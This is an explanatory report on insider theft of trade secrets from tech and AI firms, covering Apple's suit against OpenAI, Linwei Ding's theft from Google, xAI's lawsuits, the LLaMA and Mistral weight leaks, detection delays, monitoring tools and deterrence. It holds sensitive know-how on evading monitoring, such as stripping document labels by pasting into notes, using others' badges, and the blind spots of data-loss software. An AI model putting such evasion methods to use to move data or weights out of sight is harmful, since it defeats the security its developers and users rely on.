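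OpenAI denies the claims and says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. Its post of 3 August, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), says that Tan always told his team not to use confidential information from elsewhere. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for technical help after he had left, the last of them in March. Liu mostly answered from memory or told them which folder or colleague to try, and nothing in the messages explains why he would have needed to download dozens of files. The messages also show how much knowledge a company can lose even when a departing employee takes no documents, since Apple's engineers were still asking Liu to explain decisions he had worked on.

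The companies also dispute whether Apple gave OpenAI fair warning. OpenAI says that Apple never raised its specific allegations before suing. But OpenAI knew the general concern five months before the suit, because the first email from Apple's outside lawyer to OpenAI's general counsel had a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. In February, the lawyer also mistakenly sent the general counsel an email meant for a former Apple employee, which thanked him for a phone call that he and the lawyer had never had.

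Judge Davila has this case as well. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents faster and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, but that Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

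OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues, as Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October. It also requires the defendants to preserve evidence and to give Apple's expert exact copies, called forensic images, of devices and accounts that hold Apple information. The order made Apple's request for an injunction moot and did not settle whether anyone took trade secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). OpenAI gives up little by agreeing if its denials are true, but the images may reveal copied files if they are false.

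Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the accused worker had come from Apple, stayed at OpenAI for six months and then gone back. OpenAI says he sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day, 2 June, and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple leaders. Apple says it found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that the phone numbers OpenAI cited did not match the worker's. OpenAI has not filed a claim, but it asked the court for time to investigate and bring counterclaims if it finds grounds.

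The agreed imaging covers the devices of 14 OpenAI employees, according to Stanciuc. On 28 October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI must also tell Apple more about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. The trial will not begin until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). OpenAI might be selling its first device by then.

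### Licensing the technology and hiring its makers

Large companies can get a start-up's technology and best people without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its models. Microsoft reportedly also paid Inflection to waive any legal claims over the hiring. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

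These deals remove much of the usual trade secret problem because the owner has agreed to the transfer, and a licence can cover model weights. But Google's licence was not exclusive, so after Cognition's purchase two competitors could lawfully use some of the same technology, and each employed people who knew how it worked. It could be very hard to tell whether one of those people was using something the licence covered or something it left out.

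A licence also covers only what the start-up has the right to share. If Uber had licensed Otto's lidar and hired its engineers instead of buying the company, it would have had the same trouble with Google's files. A buyer in this kind of deal may examine the company less thoroughly than in a full acquisition, because it is not taking on the company's debts and contracts, but it has just as much reason to examine the people it hires.

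### What a buyer can do before closing

The most direct step is a forensic check of the engineers' devices and accounts. Uber's check of Otto found Levandowski's Google files. Such a check is most useful if the buyer can still cancel the deal when it gets the results, and it should cover more people than the five checked at Otto. Even a thorough check can miss stolen material, because the buyer does not have the former employer's secrets to compare with what it finds. An investigator at XTAL might have noticed ASML's name in the source code, but would have had more trouble recognising a copied method that an engineer had rewritten.

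A cheaper option is a written declaration in which each engineer states that they have kept nothing from previous employers, or lists what they still have. A thief can lie, as the engineers who left for XTAL apparently did when they told ASML about their plans. Declarations are more useful with honest people who have forgotten about an old synchronised folder. The buyer should have lawyers arrange the return of any material they declare, because an engineer who quietly deletes it may seem to be destroying evidence. Clear instructions can also protect the buyer in court. The advice from Rivos's chief executive helped get the claims against the company dismissed, though some of the engineers allegedly brought files anyway.

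A buyer can also quarantine new hires by keeping them away from any product that competes with their old one. Uber let Levandowski work on a competing product until after Waymo had sued. Quarantine is hard to justify in an acquisition because the buyer has usually paid for the experience it would have to leave unused. Rivos could hardly have hired dozens of Apple's chip engineers and kept them from designing chips. Quarantine is more realistic for a few people who recently had access to the most sensitive material.

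The alternative is to have a separate team develop the competing product, with no access to the new hires or their files, and keep dated records of its decisions. This would have helped Uber if its engineers did work independently, because they could have shown why they placed the laser diodes as they did. It would not help a company like XTAL, where the stolen code was already on a server that the whole team could access.

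Checks made before an acquisition closes also miss everyone who joins later. OpenAI bought io in 2025, and Liu left Apple in January 2026. Apple alleges that much of the misconduct occurred in job interviews, before the candidates worked for OpenAI. A company that buys a team and keeps recruiting from the team's former employer would need to brief its interviewers and repeat the checks with every new hire.

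## What have insiders taken from AI companies so far?

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case of an insider taking secrets from a company that trains frontier AI models. Ding copied notes about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its models, but he took no weights. He did this for almost a year without anyone at Google noticing.

### Fourteen thousand pages of notes

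Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its data centres. His job was to help graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use for training, run efficiently in large numbers. The job gave him access to internal documents about both the hardware and the software.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts what he took into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip Google designs, and the software that manages it. Two cover the machines and software Google builds around the GPUs it buys. The last two describe a custom network card that moves data between machines with little delay. Any rich company can buy GPUs, but getting thousands of them to work on one model without waiting for each other is much harder, and Google had spent years learning how.

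Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google account. Google's software for detecting suspicious uploads relied partly on labels such as a document's author or its original folder. A member of Google's security team testified that pasting the text into a new note removed those labels, according to The Wire China, which reported from the trial. The software was also recording about six million uploads and downloads a day.

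A Google engineer took the first batch, 129 files, on 21 May 2022 and the last of that series on 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They based their case on only 105 of those documents.

Ding had kept extensive notes since he joined Google, on everything from chip networking to a self-help book, so he could have wanted a record of his work. But he started uploading them in the same month that he had a video call with a Chinese company looking for a chief technology officer.

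Ding's route, like copying a chip recipe by hand, would work for taking a training method but not a file of weights. A page that explains how to prepare data or schedule a training run looks much like the pages Ding took, so a developer's monitoring software would have the same trouble recognising it.

### Two start-ups in China

Ding had been looking for work in China since 2020. A recruiter put him in touch with six companies there, without success. One thought he had too little experience of GPU research. Another worried that Google's systems were so specialised that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere.

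In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He took it without telling Google. That August Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell colleagues about Google's intranet and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. This is roughly the law, except where the knowledge consists of specific secret facts. Ding still worked at Google at the time and had already uploaded nearly 600 documents.

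After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yuan and Ding planned to build a supercomputer that could train large language models. They pitched it to several leading Chinese investors in April 2023, and all declined. One firm, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail about how the system would work before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu that month and set up his own company, Zhisuan.

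Ding seems to have deceived both Google and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme in Beijing, to win a place on the programme. Prosecutors said he submitted a video of Google's technology as his own product and gave a Google vice president as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice president, someone using the address agreed to a phone call, and Ding downloaded a program for disguising his voice. It is unclear whether the call happened. MiraclePlus accepted him, and its standard deal was to invest $300,000 for 7% of a start-up.

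He presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. In his slides, he claimed that fewer than ten people in the world could build such a computing platform and that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's.

A week later, on 2 December, Ding uploaded 66 more files, some with information about employees. Google's security staff noticed and suspected that he meant to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was swiping his badge at the office in California. He said that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

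Soon afterwards Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. He resigned on 26 December. A few days later someone outside Google told the company about his presentation, and its security team finally checked his upload history. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

### Were the notes trade secrets?

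Ding's lawyers admitted that he had copied the documents but disputed almost all of the prosecution's other claims. They told the jury that Google had already disclosed much of the technology in its patents and that its confidentiality labels meant little, since one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars that Google had invested in the rest.

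Their strongest point was that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding had copied, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had said in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets themselves to staff whose work required them. Both statements can be true, because the case depended on only 105 of the copied documents, about one in twelve.

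The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts. It must have accepted that badges, login checks, monitoring and confidentiality agreements together amounted to reasonable measures, even though they had failed to stop a mid-level engineer from uploading Google's documents for a year. An AI developer that ends up in court can take some comfort from that, but it also shows how little the legal standard has to do with security.

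The judge, Vince Chhabria, refused in June to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage convictions failed because the evidence of Ding's intent dated from after the thefts. He finished uploading the stolen material in the spring of 2023. The evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn, when he courted a state-owned investor in Shanghai and applied to the government talent programme. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

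Prosecutors tried to close the gap by pointing to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer and was already dealing with those bodies. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same information again by moving it to another device. He also said prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer thought they could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial. If Chhabria's reasoning survives on appeal, an insider who copies secrets first and finds a government customer later may be guilty only of the lesser offence.

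On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals and Ding is appealing his conviction.

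On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with theft.

Prosecutors argued that the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of designing a supercomputer. But they had no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone, or even that he opened the notes after uploading them. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

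The harm seems small largely because the FBI arrived in time. Ding had an investor, a list of prospective customers and engineers in China, where he could have worked from the documents for years.

### xAI, its engineer and OpenAI

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concern secrets about models themselves. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had helped train its chatbot, Grok. According to the complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares that summer, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. He resigned a few days later.

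xAI says that it found the copying in its security logs about two weeks after that, and that Li then admitted it in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. He allegedly also admitted trying to cover his tracks by renaming and compressing files and deleting records of what he had done. xAI says that it later found more of its material, which he hadn't mentioned.

An admission like that would be stronger evidence than most owners get, because it covers both the copying and the state of mind behind it. But the public knows of it mainly through xAI's description. It also wouldn't show how valuable the files were, and the estimate that they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work comes from xAI.

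Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a temporary order against Li in early September 2025. It required him to hand over his devices and accounts, and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. The order came close to barring Li from his profession, but it was temporary and rested on evidence of copying, not just on what he knew.

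Later that month xAI sued OpenAI too, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get its secrets. xAI pointed to Li, to a second engineer who had allegedly sent source code to his own device, and to a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. It also relied on messages between an OpenAI recruiter and engineers who were copying files around that time. OpenAI denied the claims and described the suit as part of Musk's campaign of harassment against it.

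Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again, then dismissed the case for good in June. In her view, xAI had described what its former employees did without showing that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Companies routinely hire from their competitors and ask candidates about their past work, and neither practice shows that the new employer induced anyone to steal. xAI also hadn't shown that OpenAI received and used its secrets.

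Apple's first set of claims against Rivos also failed because of the distinction between the thief and the new employer. This distinction protects engineers as well as companies. If a few suspicious departures were enough to support a claim against the new employer, a large developer could force any rival that hired its staff to open its systems to inspection, and rivals would soon stop hiring those engineers.

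But the rule is hard on an owner whose secret is a training method. xAI could not see inside OpenAI's training runs, and it had little chance of obtaining documents that might show use unless it got past a motion to dismiss. An interview question about past work is also one of the easiest ways for a method to leak, because nobody has to copy a file. Apple's suit against OpenAI, which includes allegations about how a senior executive ran interviews, may show how much more an owner needs to survive such a motion.

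The dismissals did not clear Li, whose alleged copying was the subject of a separate suit. They concerned only OpenAI's responsibility for it.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Insiders have leaked model weights at least once and probably twice, but the developers had already given copies to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It published a paper about how it had trained them but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The most likely source is someone Meta had approved, although Meta has never publicly identified the person.

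Meta asked websites to take copies down, which did little good once thousands of people had them. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop. Meta kept sharing its models with researchers, and in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta lost control over who used the first models because of the leak, but it's hard to argue that the company lost much money.

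The other leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users found it surprisingly good and suspected it was Mistral's. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had made by further training Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded to make the file smaller. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark. He did not demand its removal, and joked that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

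An approved researcher or a customer's employee already had the file on a computer that the developer did not control, so neither leaker needed to defeat the developer's own security. These leaks are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to take weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, but they do show what can happen after publication. In both cases copies spread within days, and the developer largely gave up on getting them back.

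Outsiders have also stolen weights. In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells tools for writing stories and making pictures, and the weights of its image generator were soon circulating online.

### Has anyone stolen a leading developer's unreleased weights?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an insider stealing the unreleased weights of a leading AI developer. Ding took documents, xAI's complaints centre on source code and other confidential information, and the LLaMA and Mistral leakers published models that Meta and Mistral had already shared.

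This is decent evidence against one kind of theft, in which an insider publishes the weights of a leading model. People would have downloaded the model, tested it and worked out whose it was, as they did with miqu, and the developer could not have kept the theft quiet.

It is much weaker evidence against a theft by someone who kept the weights private. A company or government that obtained a copy could run it on its own hardware, study it or use its answers to train another model, and would have strong reason to say nothing. The developer might not know about the theft. Google missed Ding's uploads until 19 months after the first one, and the theft of Toshiba's data led to an arrest only after six years. Someone who copied a model's weights in 2025 might not appear in any public record yet.

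Even a developer that knew of a theft might not disclose it publicly. In July 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A theft of weights would be more embarrassing than this one, and suing over it would alert customers and investors.

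Another, more reassuring explanation is that few insiders have had much use for weights. Most of the engineers in the car and chip cases wanted a better job or a company of their own. Documents and source code help with that, and a new employer may never learn that an engineer is consulting them. But an engineer who brought a rival's model to a new job would need a cluster of expensive chips to run it, and colleagues would want to know where it came from. Stolen weights are probably most useful to governments, criminals and companies willing to hide what they are doing. An insider working for one of them would be more discreet than Ding, who advertised his plans on a stage in Beijing.

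## How were the thefts noticed, and how late?

Apple caught Xiaolang Zhang within days of the weekend when he copied its files, but Google took 19 months to find out what Linwei Ding had been uploading. Zhang resigned right after taking the files, which gave Apple a reason to look at him, while Ding stayed in his job. That probably explains the difference better than detection software does.

The table gives the time from the first known copying to when the owner discovered it. Much of its information about Weibao Wang, Jizhong Chen and Xuechen Li is still only alleged.

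| Case | Route out | First warning | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Had it reached anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Google to Uber | Download to a work laptop, then a personal one | Colleagues leaving to join him | Google's investigators | About 10 months | He was at Uber; use disputed |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | AirDrop to his wife's laptop; hardware in a box | Evasive answers when he resigned | His supervisor | Days | No evidence |
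| Weibao Wang, Apple | Copies on home devices | Heavy access in his last days | Apple, reviewing its logs | Weeks, or 21 months if he began in 2016 | He allegedly opened files in his new job |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Photographs; backup to a personal drive | Taking photographs at work | A colleague | Six months or so at most | No evidence |
| Tesla staff, to Zoox | Unclear | A misdirected email | Tesla | Unclear | Yes |
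| Moniruzzaman, Valeo to Nvidia | Download | Valeo's code on a shared screen | Former colleagues | Roughly a year or more | He had it open at Nvidia |
| Sugita, SanDisk to Hynix | Copy of Toshiba's data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; arrest after about six years | Hynix hired him and later settled |
| Kenny Wang, Micron to UMC | Copied files | Micron's files on UMC computers | UMC's own IT staff | Unclear | Yes |
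| ASML engineers, to XTAL | Hard drives | An engineer's resignation | ASML, examining his computer | Unclear | Yes, on a shared server |
| TSMC engineers, to Tokyo Electron | Phone photographs of screens | Abnormal access | TSMC's monitoring | Almost two years | Yes |
| Ding, Google | Notes saved as PDFs, then a personal cloud account | 66 later uploads, then a tip | Google's security staff, then an outsider | 19 months | No evidence |
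| Xuechen Li, xAI | Copy to his own storage | Entries in security logs | xAI | About three weeks | Not shown |

### Who noticed first

Companies discovered thefts fastest when they checked an employee's records around the time of a resignation, because they knew whose records to read. Google could have found Levandowski's download as soon as he left in January 2016, but nobody looked until a number of colleagues had followed him.

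Automated monitoring gave the first warning in only two of these cases, and it was late both times. In TSMC's case, prosecutors began their searches 17 days after the company complained, according to the Taipei Times, but the leak had started almost two years earlier.

Google's investigator interviewed Ding just six days after he uploaded the 66 files in December 2023. Ding said he wanted them as evidence of his work, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. By then he had also uploaded 4,374 screenshots, The Wire China reported. Google had detected the December upload, but nobody used it as a reason to search his earlier uploads.

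Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google's staff checked the security cameras only after the outside tip, and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December. The investigator interviewed Ding on 8 December, and could have discovered the discrepancy that day by asking where he was and comparing his answer with the badge records.

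People notice things that logs don't record, such as a colleague taking photos or an engineer speaking on stage. But the people who notice may not be on the owner's side. When UMC's IT staff saw Micron's files, a UMC manager responded by keeping the engineers' laptops off the network.

Owners learned mainly by luck that a competitor had their material. Waymo received a supplier's email by mistake, a Zoox employee emailed an old Tesla address, and Moniruzzaman shared the wrong window. An owner's monitoring can show that files have left, but not whether they are on another company's computers, so without such a mistake the owner may have to sue to find out more.

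### When departing staff copy files

Research on a larger number of thefts supports checking people who leave. The CERT Program at Carnegie Mellon University has collected hundreds of insider crimes from US court records and news reports. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 48 thefts of intellectual property, more than half of the insiders took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

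The researchers then asked how far back a company should look when someone resigns. Of 93 intellectual property cases in the database, they could use 26, in which the insider stole before leaving, the employer found out afterwards and both the last theft and the departure had exact dates. They fitted a curve to the gaps between those dates. Under that curve, the share of last thefts that fall within the final *d* days of employment is

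1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*

This gives about a third for three weeks and about 70% for 60 days. Looking back further than about 130 days adds very little.

The 70% figure comes from the curve rather than directly from the 26 cases. The curve fitted the cases poorly, and a standard statistical test found a significant difference between them. Moore and colleagues used the curve anyway because they had so few cases, and they thought it would overestimate how far back a company needs to look.

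The figure also covers only the last theft, which may not be the important one. A 60-day check would have caught Levandowski, who copied the server's contents 47 days before he resigned. It would have found Ding's 66 files from December 2023, but not the main series, which he had finished almost eight months before he resigned. It would have missed the TSMC engineers, who were still employed while the photographs were going out.

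An earlier CERT study, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), examined how insiders took information in 50 cases. They used work email in 30% of cases, removable media such as USB drives in 30% and remote access to the network in 28%. Most of the thefts took place on the employer's premises and almost half during normal working hours, so a rule that flagged only late-night activity would have missed many of them. Both studies are more than a decade old, and in the newer car, chip and AI cases, personal cloud accounts and phone cameras have largely replaced email.

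### Whom the owners sue

Most trade secret suits are against people the owner knew. Levine and Seaman (2018) read the complaints in 486 federal suits from the first year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, May 2016 to May 2017. In 66% of them, at least one defendant was a current or former employee, and in 26% a current or former business partner. 10% involved no evident earlier relationship, and 9% alleged hacking. Earlier studies they cite found current or former employees in 59% of federal cases from 2008 and 77% of state cases from 1995 to 2009.

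These shares measure who gets sued, not exactly who steals. An owner can hardly sue a hacker it cannot identify, but it knows a former engineer's name and usually has a contract with them. In the study, 81% of the employees had signed a confidentiality agreement. Small thefts may not be worth a lawsuit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the data mostly exclude disputes that went to private arbitration, as Google's with Levandowski did.

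The complaints also contain only allegations, and most have little to do with engineering. Customer information and business information each appeared in 58% of them, technical information in 39% and software in 22%. Six of the 486 suits concerned knowledge of what does not work, such as failed experiments. This is some of the most useful knowledge an AI researcher could take to a competitor, and they could take it without leaving a trace.

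### What monitoring tools can see

An access log records who opened a file or database, when, and from which device. It covers reading as well as copying, which helps detect someone who opens a file only to photograph the screen. But it does not show why the person opened the file or what happened next, and it will list the wrong person if someone used another person's password.

Behaviour monitoring software analyses such logs automatically. It learns what is normal for each person and device, and raises an alert when the volume jumps or someone opens something new. Zhang's last weekend, with more database activity than in the nine months to March, would have stood out. Ding would have been harder to spot, because he had been copying work material into his notes since he joined and only the uploads were new.

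Data-loss prevention software checks material leaving an organisation, for example by email, web upload or USB drive. It looks for confidentiality labels, particular words or passages that match known documents, and can block the transfer. It works only on the channels it covers and the content it recognises, so it cannot detect someone photographing a screen or copying text into a notebook. Ding's pasted notes no longer carried the labels that Google's software relied on.

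Accounts with AI tools are a newer source of records. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, the hospitality platform Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a company-paid account with the chatbot Claude to plan his move to a rival. Dorsia says he ignored Claude's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

Each source of evidence covers only part of a theft, so newer systems combine several. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) lists the signs of each activity. A bulk export shows up in file access records and large downloads, while preparing to move data leaves compressed archives, new folders and unusual growth in storage. In the paper's simulated company, a basic system wrongly confirmed 33.7 threats per run. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut that to 0.2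 but delayed confirmation, and files could be leaving in the meantime.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared eleven kinds of detection in a simulated company modelled on Google, with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulated attacks included theft of model weights. Simple rules that matched known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A system that added up weak signals about linked people, devices and accounts found 65% with no more than one false alarm a day.

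Those results are a best case, as Canale acknowledges, because the simulated company logs everything. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found halved when the company grew tenfold. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the systems found a test attack team's activity only once within that limit.

### Why false alarms matter

False alarms are a serious problem because thieves are rare. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit a detection system's performance, rather than the share of attacks it can detect.

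Suppose 5,000 employees can reach a company's secrets and five of them are stealing this month. A tool flags 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags four thieves and about 50 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a thief is

(5 × 0.8) ÷ (5 × 0.8 + 4,995 × 0.01) ≈ 4 ÷ 54 ≈ 7%

If the tool caught every thief, the share of flagged employees who are thieves would rise only to about 9%. If it instead raised a tenth as many false alarms, that share would rise to 44%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, since a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of employees. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) therefore scores detectors mainly on how many thieves they find and how many of their alerts are correct.

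The same arithmetic helps explain why checks at resignation work so well. If all five thieves were among 100 people who resigned that month, checking only those 100 would flag the same four thieves and about one innocent person. An investigator could investigate five people thoroughly. With 54 people, most of them innocent, the investigator may start accepting explanations too easily, which might be part of what went wrong with Ding.

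Companies can use AI to sort the alerts. In Canale's tests, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks.

### The thefts nobody found

The table includes only thefts that were discovered, so its delays probably underestimate how long insider thefts generally go unnoticed. The delays for recent thefts are especially likely to be too short, because the table includes those discovered quickly, such as the one xAI discovered after three weeks, but not those still undiscovered.

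Catch rates have the same problem. Moore and colleagues write that reviewing the last two months before departure would catch about 70% of insiders who steal intellectual property. Their sample includes only insiders who were eventually found out, and nobody knows how many others there were. It also leaves out those whose employers caught them before they left and those who never left.

The recorded cases also overrepresent some methods of theft. Hanley and colleagues chose their 50 cases because the thefts would probably have left technical traces, so their percentages provide little evidence about thefts that used photographs, handwritten copies or memory. Carelessness also makes a theft more likely to be recorded, as with Ding and the Zoox employee who emailed Tesla twice.

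Owners don't disclose many of the thefts they discover. In a 2010 survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, respondents said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without taking legal action or involving the police. A company that wants to avoid publicity has little reason to report a theft if it got the files back, so the public record may also be missing some of the thefts that were caught fastest.

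Court records leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so a company could get a better estimate of its own catch rate by staging thefts. It could ask trusted employees to copy harmless files by different routes, then record how many attempts its security staff noticed and how quickly.

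## Did lawsuits and prosecutions deter later thefts?

Nobody knows how many trade secret thefts the threat of punishment has prevented, because an engineer who thinks about copying files and decides against it leaves no record. Lawsuits have probably made large companies more careful about what new hires bring with them. There is much less reason to think penalties deter individual engineers, and hardly any to think they deter people who can move beyond the courts' reach.

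### When theft pays

Economists treat deterrence as a comparison between what a thief gains and what they risk. Let *G* be the gain from taking a secret, compared with leaving without it. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught and punished, and *L* the loss that would follow. On average, theft pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*

The table applies this to an engineer changing jobs, a company that would use the engineer's files, and a thief who lives safely abroad. The numbers are made up for illustration.

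| | Gain (*G*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Loss if punished (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Average profit from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer changing jobs | $200,000 | 5% | $3 million | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Hiring company | $60 million | 10% | $300 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Person safe abroad | $500,000 | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 | $470,000 |

The engineer's loss includes legal fees, years of lower pay and the amount they would pay to avoid prison. If the chance of punishment doubled to 10%, the expected loss would rise to $300,000 and the theft would no longer be profitable. Doubling the loss to $6 million would have the same effect.

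Even a tenfold increase in the loss would leave the theft profitable for the person abroad. To deter this person, a government has to greatly raise the chance of punishment or reduce the gain, for example by making it hard for the new employer to buy equipment or raise money.

Engineers often gain little from stealing files, because most experienced engineers can get the new job without them. That should make theft fairly easy to deter. But many engineers copied files anyway, which suggests that they thought they had almost no chance of getting caught, or did not think about it at all. Someone who keeps copying for months without consequences, as Ding and the TSMC engineers did, has some reason to think the chance is low.

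### Why getting caught matters more than the sentence

Studies of actual crime don't support the formula's assumption that a higher chance of punishment and a heavier punishment are interchangeable. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of what happens afterwards.

Nagin relies most on five studies. In a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made many of them pay. The other four studies looked at heavier punishments:

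- In California, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one such conviction, but the extra prison time probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.
- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases to federal court to get longer sentences, with no apparent effect on gun crime.
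- Two studies looked at young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Neither found convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any. One likely reason is that much of what offenders suffer comes from the arrest itself, through the reaction of family and friends and the loss of a job. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research institute, says that offenders also know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

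Researchers agree less about whether the speed of punishment deters. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect unclear even in theory, since someone facing prison might prefer to get it over with.

None of these studies involved engineers stealing designs. Engineers have more to lose from an arrest than most people in the studies did, because few technology companies will hire someone accused of stealing from a previous employer. If anything, that should make getting caught a stronger deterrent. But engineers may also be better at avoiding detection, or at least more confident that they can.

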